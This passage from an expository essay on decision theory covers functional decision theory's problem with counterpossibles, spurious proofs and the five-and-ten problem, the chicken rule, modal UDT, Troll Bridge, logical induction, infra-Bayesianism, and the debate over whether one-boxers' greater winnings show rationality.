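The same approach should work for Schwarz's version. The agent can assign probabilities to scenarios where, in her own terms, the axioms hold but δ returns "two boxes". The theorist can calculate an expected utility from these probabilities in the usual way. But the agent can no longer rely on ordinary logic to work out what else is true in those scenarios. The laws of probability don't determine which scenarios she should consider either. She could obey them and still be certain that the box would be full if δ returned "two boxes", or certain that it would be empty.

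### Would a similar program have changed too?

Suppose that the agent runs a program called Player, and the predictor runs a shorter program called Model. Different people wrote them, but Model has matched Player in every test so far, and both now return "one box". If Model would also have returned "two boxes" had Player done so, the functional agent should take one box. If Model would still have returned "one box", the opaque box would be full either way, and she should take both.

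*Cheating Death in Damascus* says that the agent's and predictor's outputs should change together even if the predictor's program is "a decent but imperfect approximation" of the agent's. It adds that this requires a theory of similarity between algorithms, which nobody has. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), thinks that there is no fact for such a theory to describe, such as whether the successor to one version of the AI model Claude would have returned something else if that version had. The post concludes that functional decision theory gives no advice in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. Kocurek lists three families of accounts of counterpossibles that might settle whether the outputs would change together.

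Nolan's impossible worlds, which Williamson and Sandgren used to keep the laws of nature fixed, include worlds where a mathematical truth fails. We then need to know which world is closest among those where Player returns "two boxes". If it is the world with the fewest changes to mathematical facts, only Player's output changes and Model still returns "one box". If it is a world where the general truth that the programs agree still holds, both outputs change. MacAskill suggests a third answer in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which is that a world with different mathematics might not contain atoms or boxes, because the laws of nature depend on mathematics. Lewis could test his ranking of worlds against what people say about Nixon and the button, but people have too few settled opinions about Player and Model to test a ranking in the same way.

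Schwarz also asks what else would stay fixed if the procedure gave a different output in Newcomb's problem. If its outputs in other problems would change too, an agent might take one box because of what she would gain in those problems.

**Causal models with necessary facts.** Jonathan Schaffer, Alastair Wilson and others allow a causal model to include necessary facts as nodes, which can then be set to values they could not have. Yudkowsky's timeless diagrams do something similar. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, discusses graphs of this kind and a method based on searching for proofs.

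Three simple graphs would explain why Player and Model agree. An arrow could run from Player's output to Model's, an arrow could run from Model's output to Player's, or a shared node could have an arrow to each. Setting Player's output changes Model's only in the first graph. In the third, we have to set the shared node to change both. Yudkowsky could do this easily for Andy and his copy because they run the same computation. If the two programs are different, we have to specify what the shared node represents.

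*Operationalizing FDT* tries to derive the arrows from an agent's uncertainty about mathematics. Yudkowsky's two calculator displays are correlated only while you don't know the product, which suggests that the product is upstream of both. To apply this test to facts the agent already knows, the method has to restore the agent's earlier uncertainty. One proposal is to rewind a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. But a correlation between Player and Model fits all three graphs. The post acknowledges that several graphs can fit the same probabilities and expresses the hope that adding more variables will usually narrow them down, but one step of its procedure still relies on intuition.

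**Shifts of interpretation.** We can evaluate "If Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets" by using the word "planet" differently, without imagining a different solar system. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak treat counterpossibles in a similar way. To suppose that Player returns "two boxes", you interpret the words so that this sentence is true, then ask what else is true on that interpretation. Model plausibly returns "two boxes" too if you think of it as "the program that imitates Player", but it doesn't if you think of it as a particular list of instructions.

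Kocurek likes this approach because it explains how we could know anything about counterpossibles, namely by exploring other interpretations. He admits that context determines which interpretations are reasonable and that the problem therefore "lingers". This is a serious gap for a decision theorist, because the money in the box doesn't depend on how the player describes the predictor's software.

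All three accounts can represent either answer about Model, but choosing between the answers requires a further judgement about similarity, arrows or context. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which rankings or graphs earn them the most. That could produce a useful tool, but what the agents learned would depend on the predictors they met in training.

A simpler answer uses statistics. If Model has matched Player 97% of the time, the agent could suppose a different output and expect Model to match it with 97% probability. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns the theory into an updateless version of evidential decision theory. An agent would then have to take one box because of a gene that merely correlates with two-boxing.

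Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't solve this problem. A program could scan people for a harmless lesion, then damage the health of those who have it and make them more likely to smoke. The program's output would correlate with the agent's, so under the revised theory she should not smoke.

### The two calculators and the sharp switch

MacAskill argues that even the idea of running the same algorithm is unclear. Imagine an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. For 6288 + 1048, ours shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that no fact about the machines themselves determines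 which description is right. Whether a simulation runs your algorithm would then depend on how we interpret its output.

A looser definition of "same algorithm" creates the opposite problem. If a physical system runs your algorithm whenever some suitable mapping links its states to the algorithm's steps, then a great many things run it, and part of the US economy might be one of them. Supposing a different output would then mean supposing a different economy too, and that difference could matter more than the million dollars.

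MacAskill's other worry is about increasingly sophisticated predictors. Suppose that some physical condition makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in it. A functional agent treats this like the smoking lesion and takes both boxes. Now suppose that the money appears because a person checks for the condition and fills the box. Then consider a series of cases in which she understands the player a little better each time, until she is a full predictor. At some point in the series the theory must switch from two boxes to one, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a tiny change could matter.

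*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes both ends of this range but doesn't say where the boundary is. If Death's appointment book reliably lists where you will be, its entries depend on your algorithm, even if Death knows nothing about how you think. But if 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, her prediction doesn't depend on your algorithm and you should take both boxes.

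A decision theory can switch its advice without being flawed. Evidential decision theory switches when the predictor's reliability passes 50.05%, and any theory that recommends one of two acts has to switch somewhere. MacAskill objects that functional decision theory can switch while the predictor's reliability stays the same. An agent could avoid a sudden jump by assigning a probability to the claim that the prediction depends on her algorithm. But if MacAskill is right about the calculators, there may be no fact about whether it does.

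Demski suggests accepting that an agent should take both boxes against crude predictors. MacAskill answers that this gives up much of the reason for wanting the theory. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, such a predictor can do better than chance by knowing only where players come from. He says that people who find one-boxing attractive don't seem to be relying on the predictor having run a simulation.

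### A gene test and a simulation that always agree

Bentham's Bulldog describes two predictors that use different methods but always make the same prediction. One tests for a gene that has a 99.9% correlation with two-boxing but isn't caused by it. The other runs a simulation of the player that is also 99.9% accurate and makes exactly the same mistakes. In both cases, the opaque box holds $3,000 if the predictor predicts one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the second box holds $1,000.

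With the gene test, the functional agent is supposed to take both boxes, because her output doesn't affect her genes and she gains $1,000 whatever they are. With the simulation, she is supposed to take one box, since that is worth

0.999 × 3,000 = 2,997

and two-boxing is worth only

0.999 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 4,000 = 1,003

Bentham's Bulldog thinks this violates an obvious principle, Equivalent Predictions: if two methods always give the same prediction, it shouldn't matter which one the predictor used. Suppose each method sends a signal to the machine that fills the box, and the machine acts on whichever arrives first. The two signals are always the same, so it seems absurd to care which one arrives first.

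A functional decision theorist can reply that two things that always agree might have disagreed under other circumstances. Two thermometers in one room may show the same temperature every day for years, but you could change one reading without the other by warming one thermometer with your hand. If your prize depends on one of the readings, it therefore matters which one. Similarly, if the agent's algorithm had been different, the simulation's output might have changed while the gene stayed the same.

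That reply works if the agreement is only a fact about past games. If something guarantees the agreement whatever the agent's algorithm returns, the simulation can't change unless the gene does. One defender of functional decision theory used this point to argue that the theory treats the two predictors alike. On this view, the gene doesn't depend on the agent's output, so the simulation doesn't either, and she should take both boxes in both cases. That satisfies Equivalent Predictions, but it means that even a 99.9% accurate simulation of the agent might not depend on her decision. To know whether it does, she has to know which facts would have stayed the same if her algorithm had returned something else, and the story doesn't specify them.

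### Pragmatic functional decision theory

A reply published in July 2026, a few days after the Bulldog's post, gives up on defining algorithmic identity and on counterpossibles. Its "pragmatic FDT" counts a connection between the agent and something else only if the agent can find a mapping between the two processes, test it and profit from it. The agent decides in four steps:

1. Work out what causal decision theory recommends and how much it is worth. This is the baseline.
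2. Look for processes in the world that probably match her own decision process.
3. For each match, find the best choice on the assumption that whatever she chooses also sets the matching process. Weight the result by the probability that the match is real, and use the causal calculation for the rest.
4. Adopt the best choice found this way if it is worth more than the baseline. Otherwise, follow the baseline.

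Two processes match if one becomes the other when you relabel their inputs and outputs. If f and g are the processes and φ is the relabelling, this means that

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that matters. The two calculators pass this test. Leave the inputs alone, reverse the sign of each output, and one calculator becomes the other, whatever the minus sign means abroad. Nor does the agent need to worry about the US economy, because nobody has found a match there that she could use.

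She looks for matches using ordinary methods. Copies of one program are the easiest case. For programs with different code, she can feed both a wide range of inputs and try hard to make them disagree. If somebody claims to predict people, she can run randomised trials to check whether the predictor is following their decisions or something that merely correlates with them. This gives the following advice:

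| How the predictor works | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Goes by nationality, which the agent can't change | Take both boxes |
| Relies on a perceptive person's gut feeling | Usually take both boxes |
| Simulates the agent | Take one box |
| Simulates an agent who can tell whether she is in a simulation | Take one box if simulated and both if real |

On this view, MacAskill's sharp switch happens when a usable match appears, and the advice switches back when the agent becomes clever enough to recognise a simulation.

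Taken literally, though, the four steps fail in the easiest case, where the agent is certain that the predictor ran a perfect copy of her. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000. But if she expects to take one box, she believes that the opaque box is full, so she returns to the causal baseline of taking both, which is worth $1,001,000. Once she expects to take both, she believes that the opaque box is empty, so the baseline falls to $1,000 and taking one box looks better again. She keeps changing her mind whenever she notices what she is about to do, like the man in Damascus.

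The agent can avoid this by using the match to value both acts. The calculation is then the same as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and one-boxing is better whenever the match has more than a one in a thousand chance of being real. The perceptive person in the table has some real insight into how players decide, so the agent should usually take one box against her too.

The proposal's handling of the gene test is also weaker than it appears. It rejects a match between decisions and genes because nobody has seen a gene change with a decision, but nobody has seen yesterday's simulation change with today's decision either. To show that a simulation follows an agent, an experimenter can edit the agent's program before the predictor copies it and see whether the prediction changes, which is an ordinary causal experiment on the earlier program. The experimenter can also give both programs many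 inputs and count how often they agree, which measures a correlation. Neither experiment shows what Model would have returned for this input if Player, with its code unchanged, had returned something else. Step three assumes that the matching process would have changed too.

Pragmatic FDT therefore moves the problem to the choice of tests and to that assumption. This is still an improvement for programs that people can copy, edit and run again, because engineers can measure how often two programs agree and how a predictor responds to a change in the code. But if two agents came to reason alike independently, editing one does not affect the other. The case for cooperating then depends either on the correlation between them, which evidential decision theorists already take into account, or on the counterpossible that pragmatic FDT was meant to avoid.

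## How an agent that knows its own code can go wrong about options it rejects

A program that can read its own code may be able to prove what it will do before it does it, and such a proof can ruin its reasoning about the other options. Kocurek thinks that counterpossibles are a problem for few human agents but perhaps for artificial ones. Logicians have studied the artificial case by treating the agent and its world as two programs. In a model that Vladimir Slepnev published in 2011, the agent reads both programs and looks for proofs of statements of the form

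A = a → U = u

where A is the agent's output and U is the payoff that the world program returns. Once it has proved one such statement for each option, it takes the option with the highest payoff. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs do.

The arrow is the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. "If 7 is even, then 7 is a million" is therefore true. By the same rule, an agent that can prove it won't take an option can also prove that taking it pays nothing, or a million dollars, or any other amount. So even though the agent only has to prove things, it may still need a theory of counterpossibles.

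### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The world program returns 5 if the agent outputs 5, and 10 if the agent outputs 10. In the version in *Embedded Agency*, the agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

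You would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the $10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". If arithmetic can prove that P is true if provable, then it can prove P itself:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. This is surprising, because it seems that a reliable system should be able to prove it for every statement.

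The proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself, as *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) explains. Suppose arithmetic proves □P → P.

1. Construct a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".
2. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too. So is "S is provable", because arithmetic can check any proof of S. Together these give a proof of P.
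3. By the starting assumption, P is then true. We have now shown that if S is provable, then P.
4. That is equivalent to S, so we have proved S.
5. S is therefore provable, and P follows by step 3.

To apply this to the two bills, let P be the statement "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". The agent's system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search will then turn up a proof of P, or of some other statement on which $5 pays more than $10. In either case the agent outputs 5.
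3. The world program returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't output 10. The second half of P has a false "if" clause, so it is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid and P is true, but the agent's rule for choosing is mistaken. Step 4 establishes only a material conditional, which is true only because the agent leaves the $10 alone. The rule that the agent follows in step 2 treats that conditional as the counterfactual "if I took the $10, I would get nothing", and the agent leaves the $10 alone for that reason.

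Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Further thought won't help the agent, because it has made no logical error. It also never takes the $10, so it never finds out what it would have got.

The result depends partly on the agent's instructions, which make $10 the default. An agent that instead uses the first proof it finds about each option, looking at short proofs first, takes the $10 because it can read the true payoffs straight from the world's code. However, the problem can return in a more complicated world. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a world program that carries out a long calculation before it returns 10. A proof of the true payoff has to work through that calculation, while a spurious proof only has to show that the agent never reaches it.

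Limiting the length of proofs doesn't solve this. The agent needs a high limit to find legitimate proofs about complicated worlds, but a high limit also lets in spurious proofs, and the programmer can't tell from the world's code where to set it.

### Doing whatever you prove you won't do

Vladimir Nesov suggested that the agent first look for a proof that it won't take some option, and take that option at once if it finds one. This is the chicken rule, named after "playing chicken with the universe". If arithmetic proves only truths, the agent will never find such a proof, because acting on it would make the proved statement false.

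The rule also blocks the spurious proof. The agent can prove from the world's code that A = 10 → U = 10. If it could also prove A = 10 → U = 0, it could prove that it doesn't output 10, which the rule excludes.

Slepnev showed that an agent with this rule takes one box in Newcomb's problem. As in Dai's account, the world program runs the agent once for the prediction and once for the choice. The agent can prove from the code that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, and the chicken rule ensures that it can't prove any other payoff for either choice. The agent needs no graph of logical dependence and no ranking of impossible worlds. But the proof works because the predictor runs the agent's own program, and that is also the case that gives functional decision theorists the least trouble.

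The agent needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can determine whether any given statement is provable. No computer can do that, but Slepnev's aim was to define a good choice rather than build something that makes one. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) raises the deeper worry that an agent that plays chicken is sabotaging its self-knowledge, and might delete the chicken rule if it could edit its own code.

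Benson-Tilsen also proved that no milder remedy works for a simple class of agents. These agents know the order in which they check the possible payoffs of each option. An agent that first checks whether the $5 bill pays 5 and whether the $10 bill pays 0 will take the $5, by an argument much like the one above. The only search order that guarantees the best choice in every world starts with the highest possible payoff for every option. This is another form of the chicken rule, because if the agent could prove that it wouldn't take an option, it could also prove that the option pays the maximum, which would make the option attractive.

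### Searching from the best outcome down

An agent using modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory, goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks its options in turn and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default option. The theory is called modal because it describes the agent and the world in provability logic, a modal logic in which the box symbol means "provable".

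With the two bills, the agent first looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays $10. Because taking the $5 pays only $5, such a proof would imply that the agent won't take it. But the agent would take the $5 if it found the proof, so no such proof exists. The agent then looks for a proof that taking the $10 pays $10, finds one, and takes the $10.

Benja Fallenstein proved a more general result about "fair" problems, where the payoff depends only on what the agent does and not on how it decides. If a problem can be proved fair in arithmetic, modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get, as long as it can use some extra true axioms about the problem. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* replaces these axioms with the single assumption that arithmetic is consistent in a strong enough sense.

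How strong the assumption must be depends on the problem, and no single version of the theory does best on every problem. For any given version, a world program can compute what that version would choose and give that choice a slightly lower payoff than any other. A program that always makes some other choice, without any reasoning, then does better than that version. The problem is still fair by the definition, since every agent that makes the same choice gets the same payoff.

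Fallenstein's guarantee doesn't extend to worlds that respond to what somebody can prove about the agent. This is a serious restriction for a theory meant to handle predictors. (Löb's theorem can also help such agents, because it allows two programs to cooperate by proof, as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes.)

### Graphs or proofs

Soares and Fallenstein compared proof search with the other obvious way to formalise the theory, a graph like Yudkowsky's timeless diagrams. They consider a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time. The right graph has two arrows into the opponent's act, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a source of chance. With that graph,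 cooperating is worth

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

and defecting is worth

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so the agent should cooperate. The difficulty, as before, is drawing the graph. An agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even when someone had written it in another programming language or disguised it. It would also have to settle whether programs that merely resemble it, as Model resembles Player, would change too.

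Proof search avoids the first of these tasks, because any proof of what the world returns if the agent outputs "cooperate" already covers the effects of that output wherever it occurs in the world program. But the agent needs a proof that an option leads to a definite outcome. There may be none if the world involves chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

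The method can also give absurd advice about other programs. Suppose "high" is worth 3, "medium" is worth 2 and "low" is worth 1, and we use the method to find the best output for a program that always returns "low". Because the program provably never returns "medium", we can prove that if it did, the result would be worth 3. If the search checks "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium". An agent that uses the method on itself avoids this problem, because the best-first search rules out any proof that it won't take an option. Soares and Fallenstein don't think this resolves much. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, they ask whether a rock with "low" written on it is an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to choose "high".

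Good proofs don't always lead to good results, either. In a game from Slepnev, a human and an agent that can simulate her each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that her opponent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. The agent would have done better if she had thought it couldn't predict her.

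### Options with a probability of zero

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs meets the same difficulty in another form. The evidential formula uses conditional probabilities, and the probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If the agent is certain that it won't do A, this is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0 / 0

which is undefined. An agent that knows its own code and everything that follows from it will be in this position with every option it rejects. A one-boxing program of this kind couldn't say what two-boxing was worth.

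A little uncertainty makes the formula usable, but its answers may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left-hand path, which is worth 5. The right-hand path is worth 10, but the agent would take it only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that damage would reduce its payoff by 100. Its expected payoff given that it goes right is −90, so it goes left every time, even though it would get 10 by going right undamaged. The agent mistakenly treats the damage as a result of going right, when the damage would be the cause.

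It could learn the truth by occasionally going right at random, without being able to predict when. Programs that learn by trial and error commonly do this, which is called epsilon-exploration because epsilon usually denotes a small probability. But an unpredictable act may have different consequences from a habitual one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a security guard applicant whose interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer would reject someone with a policy of stealing but might overlook a tiny chance of a random theft. If the applicant learns from her random thefts, she will conclude that stealing is profitable.

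This is again the difference between an act and a policy. A causal theorist would say that the random theft correctly shows the effects of the theft itself, and that getting the job depends on something else. Likewise, an agent in Newcomb's problem would learn to take both boxes from random choices that the predictor can't foresee.

### Troll Bridge

Even the chicken rule fails in a problem that Sam Eisenstat devised and Abram Demski has presented as a story about a troll. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge or 0 for staying where it is. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10 instead.

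In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove that anything is a good idea, so this counts as a bad reason. Consider an agent that crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing pays 10. Arithmetic can then prove the following about it:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing pays −10, and suppose that the agent crosses.
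2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10. Since crossing can't pay both amounts, it is provable that the agent doesn't cross.
3. But the agent does cross, and arithmetic can prove this too by retracing its steps. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. We have shown that if it is provable that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

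The agent therefore doesn't cross the bridge. That is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent could never prove that the bridge was safe. It is much stranger that the agent can prove the bridge would explode, since you would expect it to be unsure.

The mistake does more harm when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose the agent is certain of whatever it can prove and follows the chicken rule by taking any option to which it gives zero probability. Otherwise it maximises expected utility, and it stays put if the options are equally good. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then staying put has the higher expected utility, so only the chicken rule could make the agent cross, and the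 troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10.

The size of the loss makes no difference to this argument. If the agent would lose only a millionth of a unit in an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing, it would still refuse to cross. A sensible agent would accept a small risk of a tiny loss, but this one is certain there would be an explosion if it crossed, so it sees no chance of gaining the 10.

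One reader of Demski's account defended the agent, arguing that an agent with this code would cross only if its reasoning had gone wrong, so it is right to expect a bad outcome if it crosses. An onlooker who knew the code should indeed think this on seeing the agent step onto the bridge, but Demski replies that someone who is still deciding shouldn't reason this way. He gives the example of a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reflects that only weak players put their queens in danger, and that a weak player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. Her mistake is to treat the move as evidence that she is a weak player before working out whether it is a good move.

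Causal theorists make the same complaint about the woman who gives up smoking because of the lesion. Demski has defended evidential decision theory against many such complaints, but concedes that his defences don't work for Troll Bridge. The tickle defence looks unpromising too, since this agent already knows its own code and still treats crossing as a bad sign.

The problem also counts against a more general way to tell real counterfactuals from spurious ones. Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that a consequence is genuine if its proof is short compared with any proof that the "if" clause is false. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against this with an earlier, abstract version of the bridge problem, in which one option pays 5 and the other pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and nothing if it isn't.

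### Probabilities for mathematical statements

No real agent knows everything that follows from its own code. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, sets a standard for the probabilities that a reasoner with limited computing time gives to claims about what follows. It treats these probabilities as prices, so if the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50%, anyone may buy or sell for 50 cents a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits over time.

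Such a reasoner can be unsure what its own program will output, so it needn't divide zero by zero. It can also learn from experience that two programs agree, long before it can prove that they do. An agent could use this to estimate how often a predictor's output will match its choice.

These probabilities still describe what the agent should expect if it learns that it has taken an option, but the agent wants to know what would happen if it took that option. If it rarely takes an option, it has little evidence about it, and the traders have little opportunity to correct its estimate. Exploration supplies some evidence, but it has the drawback that the security guard example illustrates.

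Logical induction doesn't solve the problem either. Demski considers an agent that uses it, explores occasionally, and faces the troll repeatedly. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses in order to explore, because that isn't a good reason either. When it isn't exploring, the agent may cross safely for a long time and collect 10 each time. But once it discovers the proof by Löb's theorem, it stops crossing, despite its long record of safe crossings.

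### Keeping counterfactuals separate

The agent could cross if it judged its options by separate counterfactual expectations, which needn't agree with what it can prove about "if I cross". It could then accept the proof that A = cross → U = −10 as a truth about arithmetic and still expect to be safe if it crosses. But someone has to explain where those expectations come from, and functional decision theorists must do the same. Demski counts any theory that judges options this way as causal, whether the dependence it describes is physical or logical. He and Eisenstat disagreed for a long time about whether the bridge is a good argument for such a theory.

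In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, each of the agent's hypotheses describes how the world would respond to every policy the agent might follow. The agent deduces nothing from its own code. A hypothesis can leave some facts open by allowing a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the agent ranks policies by their worst expected result across the set.

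In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the open fact is what the predictor foresaw:

| | The predictor foresaw one box | The predictor foresaw two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The infinite payoffs, which nobody expects to receive, are assigned to the combinations in which the prediction is wrong. They prevent an impossible combination from ever being the worst case, so the agent takes one box. They work much like the chicken rule, since both make it attractive to falsify a prediction and so remove that possibility from consideration.

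The method can fail when the prediction concerns a situation that never arises. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor leaves the large box empty if it predicts that the agent would take the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. If it predicts this of an agent that would in fact leave the $1,000, the agent never sees both boxes full and cannot prove the prediction wrong. The agent therefore gets no infinite payoff, and its worst case is the $1,000 in the small box. An agent that would take the $1,000 has the same worst case, so the method favors neither policy. But if there is any chance, however small, that the predictor fills the large box anyway, the first agent might see both boxes full and prove the prediction wrong. Its expected payoff when the predictor expects it to take the money is then infinite, so its worst case rises to $1,000,000 and leaving the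 $1,000 becomes the better policy.

Later work has focused on learning. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved limits on how much an agent must lose while it learns to act well in a world where outcomes can come from any distribution in a set, even one picked to hurt the agent. Their results cover a wide range of repeated problems but don't address how much computation the agent would need. Also in 2025, researchers at Google studied embedded Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with everything else.

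A guarantee about learning wouldn't by itself explain what went wrong on the bridge. Demski distinguishes an algorithm that merely learns to cross from an account of how an agent that trusts logic should reason about crossing, and he thinks anyone interested in counterfactuals needs the second. Experience also can't show which of two hypotheses is right if they disagree only about policies the agent never tries. The agent's choice then depends on the hypotheses it started with.

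## Does getting more money show that a choice was rational?

We can compare what players actually take home without arguing about what would have happened. Against a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, and both groups want the money. Gibbard and Harper, who defended two-boxing, raised this objection to their own view in 1978 as "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

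Gibbard and Harper answered, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis gave much the same answer in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981). He wrote that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, since "there were no millions to be had" when they chose. Most one-boxers had a million in front of them, plus $1,000 that they left behind.

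In 1999, James Joyce presented the argument as a conversation between Rachel and Irene. Rachel takes $1,000 from a psychologist who would have put $1,000,000 in her account if he had expected her to refuse the $1,000. Irene refuses and gets the $1,000,000. When Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type, Rachel admits that she does. But she is wishing for Irene's options, which were $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and she still thinks a person with those options should take the larger sum.

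Gibbard and Harper also described a version in which the player opens the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Of a million players, 10,000 find $1,000,000 in it, and only 100 of those also take the $1,000. The wealth argument seems to favour the 9,900 who leave it. But under both evidential and causal decision theory, they should take the $1,000, because they already know they have the million. So anyone who rejects causal decision theory because its followers stay poor has the same reason to reject evidential decision theory.

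Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave the $1,000, and concluded that the wealth argument must be faulty. Yudkowsky objects that they judged a rival theory by how its advice feels to people who already accept their own. He imagines Abby, whose brain has a bug that makes her pick the option that comes first alphabetically whenever she has exactly four options. She chooses an eight per cent chance of $100 over a ninety per cent chance of $10,000, and any other choice feels absurd to her. If she rejects every theory whose advice feels absurd, she will never find the bug. Yudkowsky thinks she should look at results instead, but that requires deciding which results to compare.

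### Which two amounts to compare

Suppose a player took one box and got $1,000,000. A causal theorist compares this with the $1,001,000 she would have got by taking both boxes. A critic compares it with the $1,000 that two-boxers usually get. The causal theorist keeps the contents of the box fixed and the critic keeps the predictor's success fixed, so they are again disagreeing about what would have happened if she had chosen otherwise.

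The dominance principle can't settle the dispute because, as Weirich noted, each side has its own version of it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore prefer to ask how much utility a theory's followers achieve in practice.

But counting winnings isn't neutral either. The conditional formula calculates the average winnings of people who one-box, so simply comparing averages already favours evidential decision theory. Comparing averages also leads to bad choices in medical cases. In Yudkowsky's story about chewing gum, chewers die far more often than non-chewers, although the gum protects them. Yudkowsky accepts that the better health of people who avoid gum doesn't show that they reason better.

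Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops the causal reply as a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. In an earlier version of the dialogue, Chloe complains that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. She eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, rather than the wealth they have. On a simple reading of that test, a two-boxer creates $1,000 every time she plays, because she adds it to whatever the opaque box already holds.

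### Is Newcomb's problem a fair contest?

A one-boxer who uses the wealth argument has to explain why getting richer shows that a choice was rational in Newcomb's problem when being healthier doesn't show this in the gum story. Yudkowsky answers that Newcomb's problem is "decision-determined", meaning that the payoff depends only on what the agent chooses or is going to choose, and not on how she reaches the choice or on anything else about her.

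Newcomb's problem fits this description. The player's choice matters when the predictor fills the box and again when she collects her winnings, but it doesn't matter whether she calculated expected utilities or chose the first option in alphabetical order. The gum story doesn't fit, because the gene affects a person's health whatever she chooses. A game also doesn't fit if its host hates a particular decision theory and leaves the box empty for all its followers. Nozick's original version technically fails too, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin.

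To show that a problem is decision-determined, we have to know how its payoffs come about, because a record of past results isn't enough. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who ever took the first was ill for a week, and everyone who took the second was ill for a month. But people with a different gene, none of whom has tried the second vaccine, would recover from it in a day. Someone with that gene who knows all this should ignore the record.

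Yudkowsky's agent Gloria works out which kind of choice pays best and then makes it. By construction, nobody can beat her in a decision-determined problem. Causal agents have a similar guarantee for a narrower class, which Yudkowsky calls "action-determined" problems, where an agent's payoff depends only on what she has already done. Each theory therefore does best when the problems are chosen to suit it. A causal theorist can say that the narrower class is the fair one, and Yudkowsky grants that there is "a scent of justice" in holding people accountable only for what they have done.

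He gives two reasons for preferring the wider class of problems. First, it includes the narrower class, so Gloria does as well as a causal agent there. Second, people do treat each other according to how they expect each other to act. The driver who finds a hitchhiker in the desert may notice a blush or a stutter, and if that affects her decision even slightly, the causal calculation is missing part of what determines her choice.

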